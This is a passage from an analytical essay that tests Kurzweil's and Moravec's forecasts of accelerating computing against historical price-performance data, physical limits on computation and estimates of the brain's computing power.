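This is a double exponential, because the exponent grows exponentially. Kurzweil's equations lead to the double exponential he wanted, but he made an algebra mistake, so the general formula he gives simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly.

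The model relies on assumptions that a critic would dispute. Each addition to knowledge must yield as much extra computing power as the last, but the easiest improvements usually come first. Spending must also grow exponentially for the doubling time to keep shrinking. If spending levels off, N becomes constant and growth returns to an ordinary exponential.

The boldest extension is from computing to progress in general. Kurzweil says that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to credit each decade with the rate reached at its end, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises continuously, the total is about 14,800 years. A larger difficulty is that nobody has defined a year of progress precisely enough for two researchers to measure it and get the same answer,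 whereas anyone can check the speed and price of a computer.

Kurzweil kept to the general claim in later books. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) says that acceleration applies to technologies "ranging from electronic to biological", as quoted in *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the law and the forecast of a singularity in 2045.

### One smooth curve or a break?

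The economist William Nordhaus made the most careful independent study of the long trend, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He collected data on 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006, and measured their speed relative to that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80.

Comparing an adding machine with a modern computer requires a chain of different tests. Nordhaus used addition times for the oldest machines, then formulas that also account for memory and the length of the numbers a machine handles, and finally standard sets of programs. Errors could build up in such a chain over so long a period, so he checked it by having a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary personal computer. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct test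 and 410 billion times as fast by the chained index, which is very good agreement over a range this large.

Nordhaus found that the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, with a sharp break in the trend around 1944. Before then, costs fell by 0.6 percent a year, a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero. The best machines before the Second World War were 10 to 100 times as fast as hand calculation, though Moravec put the gain at a thousandfold. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese postal official with an abacus won four of five events against the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan.

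A comparison with Kurzweil's curve makes the difference clear. He fitted this formula to the machines of the twentieth century:

computations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table shows the average doubling times that follow from his formula and from Nordhaus's statistical estimates.

| Period | Kurzweil's formula (years) | Nordhaus's data (years) |
|---|---|---|
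| 1900–1945 | 3.1 | no clear improvement |
| 1945–1955 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Nordhaus's figures support Kurzweil in showing that the trend is older than Moore's law and continued through at least two changes of technology. Computing was already improving very fast in the 1950s, before anyone sold an integrated circuit. Costs also fell faster after 1980 than before. But the doubling time lengthened for three decades and then dropped suddenly, rather than shrinking steadily. The slowest period after the war, 1975 to 1985, came soon after the first microprocessors, when a new technology should have been speeding up progress. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

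The data from before 1945 are poor. Nordhaus considered only 12 of his 32 early technologies reasonably well documented, and estimates for the same machine differ by as much as a factor of three. But errors of that size are too small to reconcile the data with Kurzweil's smooth curve, because his formula implies that computation per dollar grew about 4,700-fold between 1900 and 1939.

### The dispute with Tuomi

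In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi (2002) argued that people had extended the law from the cost of making chips to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development, often far beyond Moore's assumptions. The economist Arnold Kling summarises Tuomi as finding that, whichever version of the law one tests, the doubling time tends to be longer than people say, perhaps nearer three years than 18 months. Over thirty years, doubling every three years produces a thousandfold gain, compared with a millionfold gain from doubling every 18 months.

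In the exchange that followed, Kurzweil defended the position he had taken in 2001. He argued that transistor counts are too narrow a measure because they leave out improvements such as parallel processing and better use of memory. He said the right measure is speed per unit of cost, which includes all of them.

On that measure Nordhaus's later figures favour Kurzweil, at least for the two decades before 2006. But the answer depends heavily on what counts as the price of computing. An official American index of computer prices fell by only about 18 percent a year between 1990 and 2004, halving every 3.9 years, while Nordhaus's cost of computation halved every 1.2 years over nearly the same period. One reason for the gap is that people buy whole computers, and disk drives, cases and assembly did not get cheaper as fast as processors. In late 2005 a processor cost $218, while the computer that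 contained it cost $809. A doubling time of three years can therefore be right for whole computers and one year for their processors.

Tuomi also objected to taking better computers for granted. According to Kling, Tuomi saw the improvements as a response to demand. If so, forecasters have to explain why people will keep wanting much more computation, as well as how engineers will supply it.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

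Kurzweil's argument about S-curves raises the question of whether a forecaster can tell from the data that growth is approaching a ceiling. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every two years. The table compares unlimited growth with two logistic curves whose ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
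| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 12 | 64 | 60.2 | 64.0 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

Suppose a forecaster in year 12 has seven perfect measurements, one every two years, from the curve with the lower ceiling. The best-fitting exponential doubles every 2.03 years. It comes within 1.7 percent of all seven points and explains over 99.99 percent of the variation in their logarithms. Extended to year 40, it predicts about 880,000, but the true value is 999.

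If the curve starts far below its ceiling, its percentage shortfall from the exponential nearly equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 5 percent of the ceiling, the shortfall is about 5 percent, which any realistic scatter in the data would hide. A forecaster can also offset part of the shortfall by choosing a slightly longer doubling time, as happened here.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that every natural process of exponential growth eventually turns out to be an S-curve. He places Kurzweil's "knee" about where the S-curve starts to bend away from the exponential, and concludes that growth can continue from there by only about one more factor of ten. By the relation above, this is right if the bend becomes visible at 10 percent of the ceiling. But the position of Kurzweil's knee depends on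 the scale of the graph, so Modis cannot use it to estimate how much growth is left.

The example therefore counts against confident critics as well as confident enthusiasts. Neither a good exponential fit nor the general fact that limits exist is evidence of how close a limit is. An estimate has to come from other evidence, such as the physics of the device or the cost of the next factory.

Kurzweil would answer that a new technology will raise the limit. His evidence is that this has happened four times in computing. A record without failures is encouraging, but four is a small sample, and he chose computing as his main example after those successes. In aviation, no successor to the jet airliner has kept passenger speeds rising.

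### Milestones and the pace of everything

Technology in general has no equivalent of operations per second, so Kurzweil relies on lists of milestones such as the first cells, the first humans, writing and the computer. In his 2005 book he combined fifteen such lists and plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down toward the present.

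Modis, who compiled one of the lists, objects that the curve reflects how people choose milestones. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had made a similar complaint about Kurzweil's earlier work. He asked whether these trends can predict anything or are a game of connect-the-dots with an arbitrary selection of events.

Selection could create the pattern, because people know recent history in more detail and so tend to name more events from the last century than from any century of the Stone Age. Suppose someone lists events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on. Each gap is half the time from the earlier event to the present, so the points form a straight line. Someone in the year 1500 with the same habits would have drawn the same line, ending in 1500. If the gaps really did keep shrinking in this way, infinitely many milestones would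 fit before the day the author drew the chart.

This means that the straightness of the line is no evidence for a law, and that its slope cannot be used to predict the date of a singularity. It does not prove that progress has been constant. Tens of thousands of years passed between early inventions, and nobody believes that equally important ones were just as frequent then but left no trace.

Extending even a well-fitted line can mislead, as an example from biology shows. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) found that the functional part of the genome, in the most complex organisms of each era, doubled about every 376 million years. They extended the line back to a single pair of DNA letters, reached a date 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth, and concluded that life began elsewhere. It is at least as plausible that genomes grew at a different rate before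 the first data point, although Sharov and Gordon give reasons to think that early evolution was slower, not faster. Their main fit also has a constant doubling time. They see signs that growth was slightly faster than exponential, but the acceleration is far weaker than Kurzweil's.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) doubts that technology has accelerated at all. He compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear power, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to computers and the birth-control pill. The comparison illustrates that a millionfold improvement in chips need not change daily life more than clean water or vaccines did. But Nordmann chose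 his milestones, as Kurzweil did, so his list is open to the same objection.

Nordmann's stronger point is that Moore's law is already an extrapolation, and that enthusiasts extrapolate it again to other fields. His example is devices that send messages from people's brains to a computer. The rate rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and some expected it to match speech by 2020. Nordmann called this a fantasy, because users had to concentrate so hard to send each bit. Both sides were partly wrong. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University decoded a paralysed woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, somewhat less than half the speed of conversation. They used electrodes implanted in her brain and software that learned from examples, so progress came from a change of method, as Kurzweil would expect, but later than extrapolated.

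In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) acknowledges that Kurzweil knows every exponential eventually levels off, but disagrees with him about what happens before then. Kurzweil expects trends to continue until they meet physical limits, with wars and depressions as brief interruptions. Aaronson sees a few fragile successes that war, environmental damage or stupidity could end much sooner, and he notes that progress in transport and energy seemed to have slowed. This is a serious objection, because the law of accelerating returns does not guarantee that a civilisation will survive. Aaronson's guess that human-level AI might take centuries or millennia now looks far too long.

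### Is the eight-hour century a fair objection?

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that the twentieth century's progress equalled about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He predicted that people would make the same amount of progress again in 14 years, and then again in seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, continues the series by halving each interval, from 14 years to 7, 3.5, 1.75 and so on. By the fifteenth step, about 27 years after the start, all the technological change of the twentieth century would fit into eight hours, which Bess calls absurd.

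Bess's result would be absurd, but it does not follow from Kurzweil's rule. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive blocks of 20 years' worth of progress at the starting rate take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. The first two are close to Kurzweil's 14 and 7, but the later ones do not keep halving, and the fifteenth still takes about eleven months. By continuing the halving, Bess turned exponential growth into hyperbolic growth.

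The confusion is common. In a comment below his essay, Aaronson says that if the timescale of these explosions shrinks exponentially, one might expect a literal singularity. That is true if the timescale shrinks by a fixed fraction with every doubling. If it shrinks by a fixed fraction every decade, growth is very fast but finite at every date. The confusion comes partly from Kurzweil's comparison with dividing by zero and his remark that the acceleration is itself accelerating. But in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, an answer to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is difficult to see, rather than to a point of infinity.

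Bess's other argument does not depend on the series. In a nuclear explosion, the number of splitting atoms doubles repeatedly until the fuel runs out or the blast scatters it. Kurzweil agrees that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but thinks this limit will not matter before the twenty-second century. It is also hard to picture a century of progress in eleven months, since factories, clinical trials and power stations take years to complete. A defender would have to explain how they could all speed up.

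### The record since 2005

Kurzweil published his formula in 2001, so later data can test it. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 with tests that run real programs. The table gives doubling times calculated from its results. The figures for ordinary processors are based on how much work a chip completes in a given time, using all of its cores.

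| Period | Kurzweil's formula (years) | Ordinary processors (years) | Graphics processors (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.2 | 1.2 | – |
| 2005–2015 | 1.1 | 2.8–2.9 | 2.1 |
| 2015–2022 | 1.0 | 6–7 | 3.7 |

The formula was right for about four years after publication. Price-performance then kept improving, but the doubling time grew longer instead of shorter. From 2000 to 2022, the cost of computation on ordinary processors fell by a factor of roughly 100, or nearly 1,000 on the most favourable tests, whereas Kurzweil's formula gives about two million. Coyle and Hampton's figures for ordinary processors show that the decline in cost clearly slowed after 2005, although they say in their summary that it has slowed only since the mid-2010s.

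Their results for graphics processors use arithmetic with 32-bit numbers, as does Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), so they miss the gains from the shorter numbers that AI chips now use. Counting those gains brings the growth closer to Kurzweil's formula, but it still falls far short. Computation per dollar rose 37-fold from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300, doubling every 1.7 years, while the formula gives a rise of about 770-fold over the same period. The world's total AI computing has grown faster, but this doesn't support the formula because much of the growth comes from higher spending.

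Some recent evidence supports Kurzweil. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen faster since 2023 than its long-run average rate. Spending also rose very quickly in those years, and in Kurzweil's model higher spending shortens the doubling time. But three years with only one major change of chip generation are too few to establish a new trend, and even the faster rate is well below what his formula gives.

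Kurzweil also claimed that a new technology takes over when an old one stalls. Graphics processors and AI chips took over much of the growth when ordinary processors slowed down, but they are not the successor he described, because they use the same kind of silicon transistor and manufacturers print them with the same machines. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the gains partly to rising transistor counts and better manufacturing, and partly to designs specialised for AI. In 2001 Kurzweil himself listed parallel processing among the improvements in computer design that accompany a technology, not as a separate technology.

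His forecast of three-dimensional circuits has partly come true. Flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers, now has hundreds of layers of cells, and makers of AI chips place stacks of memory beside the processor. But the transistors that do the calculating still lie mostly in a single layer, partly because heat is hard to remove from the middle of a stack. Carbon nanotubes have also not replaced silicon. AI chips are therefore better described as a new way of using the fifth technology than as the sixth.

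A defender of Kurzweil could still call AI chips the sixth technology, since he gives no rule for where one technology ends and the next begins. Nordhaus divides the same history into seven stages, starting with calculation by hand. Without such a rule, the claim that new technologies succeed old ones is hard to refute, because almost any source of improvement can count as the new technology. The claim that the doubling time keeps shrinking is easier to test, and even if AI chips count as the sixth technology, the doubling time did not start shrinking again when they arrived.

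## How far physics lets computing go

The limits of computing cannot be inferred from its past growth, so an estimate of how long it can keep improving has to come from physics. Physicists and engineers have worked out several limits. At the pace of Moore's Law, computing would take centuries to reach the most distant ones, but a few decades at most to reach those for silicon chips. Markov distinguishes loose limits, which are too remote to constrain anything engineers build, from tight ones, which real machines can approach.

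### Heat from erased bits

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer has to give off heat when it erases information. A stored bit can be 0 or 1. Resetting it to 0 turns two possible states into one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, in the form of heat:

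E ≥ kT ln 2

Here T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 K) this minimum, the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. An experiment in 2012 confirmed the principle.

Cooling a computer on Earth does not reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit at a lower temperature T₁ releases less heat, but a refrigerator then has to pump that heat out to surroundings at temperature T. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the total energy is kT₁ ln 2 × T/T₁ = kT ln 2, the same as without cooling.

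*Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that modern logic gates use a thousand to a million times the Landauer limit each time they switch. It also puts AI hardware at 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times less efficient than the limit, but that figure treats the trillion or so operations behind each token (a word or part of a word) as avoidable. Nobody knows how to avoid most of them, so the smaller figure is the better guide to how much chips could improve. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) notes that hardware in 2026 does about 10¹² arithmetic operations per joule, while the Landauer limit allows about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule at room temperature. Dividing the second number by the first overstates the possible improvement, because each arithmetic operation changes many bits.

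Only logical operations that lose information must release kT ln 2 of heat, so computers can also get around the limit by using operations that lose none. Von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must release this heat, as Lloyd (2000) recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs. A Toffoli gate avoids this loss. It takes three bits, leaves the first two alone, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original bits.

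Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can be done using only reversible steps. The computer works out the answer, copies it, and then runs backwards to undo its intermediate results instead of erasing them. In principle, therefore, there is no minimum amount of heat that each step of a computation must release.

In practice, a reversible circuit has to move charge slowly to avoid wasting energy, use extra memory, and still erase any errors. Markov mentions superconducting circuits that, at 4 degrees above absolute zero, used less energy than the Landauer limit but apparently failed to scale up. Ordinary chips also lose 30 to 60 percent of their energy in wires and the circuits that boost signals along them, and reversible logic gates would not change that. The Landauer limit applies to irreversible computing, which is how almost every computer in use works.

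### Speed, energy and the ultimate laptop

To compute, a bit has to change from one state into another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least πħ/2E to do this, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. It follows that

operations per second ≤ 2E/πħ

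A computer can perform at most 6 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule of energy it contains. The limit depends on the energy contained, not the energy used up, so the same joule can be used repeatedly. The computer's design does not change the total, because dividing the energy among N gates makes each one run at 1/N of the speed of a single gate with all the energy.

Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, applied this bound to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², it contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. An ordinary laptop is much slower mainly because nearly all its energy is held as the mass of its particles and isn't used for computing. To use that energy, the ultimate laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 600 million degrees. It would then resemble a thermonuclear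 explosion, which Lloyd (2001) says in *HOW FAST, HOW SMALL, AND HOW POWERFUL?* would cause "relatively severe packaging problems".

Errors would slow the laptop further. It would have to erase wrong bits and radiate the heat this produced through its surface. Lloyd calculated that it would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the total output of the Sun, would have to flow through it. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run below the maximum speed.

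He also gave a less extreme figure for matter that stays solid. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would do 10⁴⁰ operations per second. This is still 10²⁵ times what a kilogram of AI hardware does today, but nobody knows how to control so many nuclei individually.

### Signals and the speed of light

Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the ultimate laptop, and in that time each of the laptop's bits could change about eight billion times. The two ends could therefore do a lot of work separately but could rarely use each other's results. Ordinary chips already have a mild form of this problem. Light in a vacuum travels 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100 chip, but signals in a chip's thin wires are much slower, and Markov notes that a signal can no longer cross a whole chip within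 one cycle.

David Fisher showed in 1988 how this delay limits parallel computing. Suppose processors fill a flat grid and a signal moves one place per time step. After t steps, only processors within about t places can have contributed to a given result. There are roughly t² of them, and each has done at most t operations, so together they have done at most about t³. A task that needs a trillion operations therefore takes at least about 10,000 steps, however many processors are available. In a three-dimensional grid, the limit is about t⁴ operations, and the same task takes at least about 1,000 steps.

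Markov considers this one of the few reasonably tight limits. Total operations per second can still grow, since a bigger machine can always do more separate tasks, but the limit restricts how quickly any single large task can finish. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise lists the time spent moving data between memory, processors and machines as an obstacle to larger AI models, even for developers with enough money and chips.

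### Turning limits into dates

Suppose a chip system does about 10¹⁵ operations per second per kilogram. Lloyd's bound is 5.4 × 10³⁵ times higher, which is 119 doublings. At two years per doubling, chips would reach the bound in about 240 years. Lloyd started from an ordinary laptop of 2000, which did about 10¹⁰ operations per second, and got a similar result, with the bound reached in about 2250. He thought it "highly unlikely" that Moore's law would last that long.

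Large errors in the limit hardly change the date at which computing would reach it. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity makes the bound a thousand times lower for highly parallel computation, which brings the date forward by only 20 years. Lloyd's bound is also measured in elementary logical steps, whereas the figure of 10¹⁵ is in arithmetic operations. If a tenth of the H100's transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 15,000 switches per arithmetic operation, and counting switches instead brings the date forward another 28 years. The assumed doubling time matters more. Computing power would reach the original bound around 2200 if it doubled every 18 months, but only around 2380 if it doubled every three years.

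Levitin and Tommaso Toffoli, a colleague at Boston University, gave a much earlier date than Lloyd. According to Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009), they expected computers to reach the quantum limit in 75 to 80 years if Moore's law held. They found that a perfect quantum computer would do 10¹⁶ times as many operations as the fastest processors of the day with the same energy. That is 53 doublings, or 80 years at 18 months each. Lloyd's date is later because he assumed engineers could also release the energy in matter. Aaronson called even 75 years extremely optimistic and expected Moore's law to last no more than 20.

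The loosest limit comes from cosmology. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman asked how much computing a civilisation could ever do. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant matter eventually recedes too fast for any signal to return, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. They imagined self-copying machines that spread at nearly the speed of light, convert matter into radiation and beam it home. This would deliver about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. The expansion also sets the lowest temperature to which a computer can cool without using more energy, which determines the minimum energy needed to process each bit. Dividing the total energy by this minimum gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the whole future, if the acceleration stays as it is.

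From this they concluded that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. Doubling every 18 months from a single bit takes 599 years to reach their total. But AI data centres with tens of gigawatts of power can already do around 10³⁰ operations a year. If each operation counts as one bit, doubling from there takes about 450 years.

### What silicon can still gain

The ceilings for present technology are much lower. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how many operations per joule silicon circuits could ever achieve, starting from thermal noise. An energy barrier of height E holds a bit in place in a transistor, and random heat pushes the bit over it with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) at each attempt. At a barrier of kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, the probability is one half, which makes the bit useless. Reducing the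 probability to one in 10²⁰ takes a barrier of 46kT, or 66 times the limit. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, and between 30 and 3,000 switches for an operation on 4-bit numbers.

They then added the energy needed to charge wires, which is proportional to the wires' length and to the square of the voltage. This energy is already large. By their figures, the arithmetic in a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching just one bit from a separate memory chip uses about 5. The capacitance of a wire per centimetre barely changed between 2007 and 2022, so most of the savings would have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages. In theory a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but the group doubted that complex circuits could work reliably at that level and assumed at least 100, compared with about 700 in current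 chips.

Sampling at random from all these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Converted to 16-bit operations, this is 207 times the efficiency of the H100. At the recent rate of one doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach that efficiency 21 years after the H100, in about 2043. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction, which puts the date between about 2036 and 2049. The estimate could be too high, because it includes only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. It could also be too low, because it leaves out reversible logic, light-based wiring and carbon nanotubes, any of which might raise the limit. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Nvidia's Rubin chips do not clearly do more operations per joule than its Blackwell chips, because the power of each chip has risen from about 1,000 watts to around 2,000.

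A ceiling on energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues give the price of an H100 in 2023 as $30,000 and the cost of its electricity over five years as about $3,000. If the chip were free, computing would be only eleven times cheaper. If it also used electricity 207 times as efficiently, computing would be about 2,300 times cheaper, which amounts to eleven more doublings of price-performance at constant electricity prices. These doublings would take about 28 years at the long-run rate for AI chips, but under ten years by Kurzweil's formula.

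The size of atoms sets another limit. Markov gives the smallest possible spacing as about one device per nanometre, even for radically new designs. Each of the H100's transistors takes up about 10,000 square nanometres, so a flat chip could in principle hold 10,000 times as many. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected that the spacing between transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

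Heat would probably limit how densely engineers can pack transistors well before the size of atoms does. The H100 gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre, roughly ten times as much as an electric hob. With 10,000 times as many transistors in the same area, each using as much power as today, it would give off more than a hundred times as much heat per square centimetre as the surface of the Sun. Transistors can therefore become much denser only if each uses far less energy or most of them stay idle.

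The table compares the limits. Each row uses a doubling time from its source or from recent data.

| Limit | What improves | Room left | Doublings | Doubling time (years) | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon circuits, central estimate | Operations per joule | 207 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 21 |
| One device per square nanometre | Transistors per unit of area | 10⁴ | 13 | 3 | 40 |
| Quantum speed limit at equal energy | Operations per second | 10¹⁶ | 53 | 1.5 | 80 |
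| Solid matter, one bit per nucleus | Operations per second per kilogram | 10²⁵ | 83 | 2 | 166 |
| Ultimate laptop | Operations per second per kilogram | 5 × 10³⁵ | 119 | 2 | 237 |
| Accelerating universe | All bits ever processed | 10¹²⁰ | 399 | 1.5 | 599 |

Progress would probably follow an S-curve and slow before it reached any of these ceilings, so the years in the table are closer to minimum times than to forecasts. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes such a curve for hardware efficiency.

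### Do the distant limits matter?

Many people who expect rapid progress accept that computing has limits but think they are too distant to matter. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) agrees that physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. But he argues that today's computers are so far from the limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would change the world enough to reasonably approximate a singularity. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at the human level. The possible bottlenecks they examine through 2030 are practical, such as electricity, chip supply and training data, and they find it plausible that computing for AI will keep growing at its recent rate.

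*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that the fundamental limits are too distant to prevent explosive economic growth this century. It finds that these limits would allow 10⁴⁰ operations a year on Earth, enough to simulate 10¹⁷ workers by one estimate of the brain's computing power. Physical law does allow this, but it would take a huge amount of energy. Even if silicon chips reached the maximum efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate, 10⁴⁰ 4-bit operations a year would take energy equal to about two fifths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. People now use energy equal to about 0.01 percent of that sunlight.

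The computer scientist Nick Szabo replies that engineers run into many practical limits long before the ultimate ones, and that nobody can predict whether they will overcome those limits. Airliners, for example, have not become faster since the 1950s, although the speed of light is about a million times higher. A distant physical limit shows only that physics allows improvement. Actual improvement depends on whether someone finds a workable design and can afford to build it.

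Hutter concedes much of this, saying that engineering difficulties may stop the process well before the physical limits. A shortage of power stations and buildings could slow it even sooner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models what happens if power, cooling and data centres cannot expand as fast as improving software requires. In one scenario, the infrastructure can supply twice the computing that the first human-level systems need, but runs short on the way to superhuman systems and delays them. If it can supply only three quarters of what the human-level systems need, it delays those too.

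Szabo also points out that exponential growth in computing cannot continue indefinitely, even if engineers reach the ultimate limits. Once every kilogram computes as fast as physics allows, more computing requires more matter. A civilisation that expands at the speed of light fills a volume that grows with the cube of time, so the volume increases eightfold between the hundredth and two-hundredth years of expansion. Computing that doubled every two years would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over the same century.

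The objection that the argument from Moore's law ignores physics therefore applies to anyone who expects unlimited computing power, but few singularity writers do. Physical law doesn't rule out computers vastly better than today's, since even solid matter would allow an improvement by a factor of 10²⁵. The objection does apply to forecasts that extend the price-performance of silicon chips much past the middle of the century without naming a replacement. Reversible logic is the most promising candidate in principle because it avoids the Landauer limit, but engineers have yet to build a large, fast processor that uses it.

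## From computing power to machine intelligence

A computer as powerful as physics allows would still need the right software before it could think. Moravec developed the best-known argument that more powerful hardware would lead to machine intelligence, working on it from the 1970s on. He estimated how many useful operations a human brain performs per second, extended the price-performance trend until a cheap computer could perform as many, and expected human-level AI at about that time. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to check both the hardware forecasts and the assumption that software would follow.

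### The retina as a yardstick

To compare a brain with a computer, Moravec needed a part of the nervous system whose work engineers could already imitate. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs also pick out edges and movement in images. In his 1998 paper, Moravec calculates as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on edges or movement in one small patch, so the retina makes about a million detections per image.
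2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 100 million per image.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, so a computer needs 1,000 million instructions per second (1,000 MIPS) to match it.
4. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Matching the whole brain therefore takes 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ operations per second.

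The first three steps draw on working programs, but the fourth relies on the doubtful assumption that every cubic millimetre of brain computes as much as a cubic millimetre of retina. Moravec also understates the retina's size. He describes it as less than a centimetre square, but a human retina covers about 11 square centimetres and is on average about a quarter of a millimetre thick. With these dimensions, the brain is only about 5,500 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to about 5 × 10¹². Scaling by the number of neurons gives an even lower estimate, because by Moravec's figures the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina.

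Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent evidence for that fraction. Later chess programs needed far less computing power. In 2009 one that ran on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, examining about 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

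Moravec found better evidence in the history of AI. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he points out that AI researchers used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s but $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Their budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper, so for thirty years their programs ran at about 1 MIPS, which he compares to an insect's brainpower. From 1990, the computing power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read print, take dictation and steer cars across the country.

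Learning methods improved in the same years, so faster hardware may not explain all of the progress. Moravec argued that learning itself depended on hardware. At 1 MIPS, programmers had to write every rule by hand, while at 100 MIPS a program could adjust many parameters from examples. The neural networks of the 2010s and 2020s support his argument, since they improved greatly as developers gave them more computation.

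### How Moravec's dates moved

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts how his estimates changed. His first estimate put him in disagreement with his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs.

| When he made it | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Machine and expected date |
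|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Switching operations in the brain | 10¹² | A million linked chips for a few billion dollars, mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | The same | 10¹² | A supercomputer, about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer, 2020 or 2030 |
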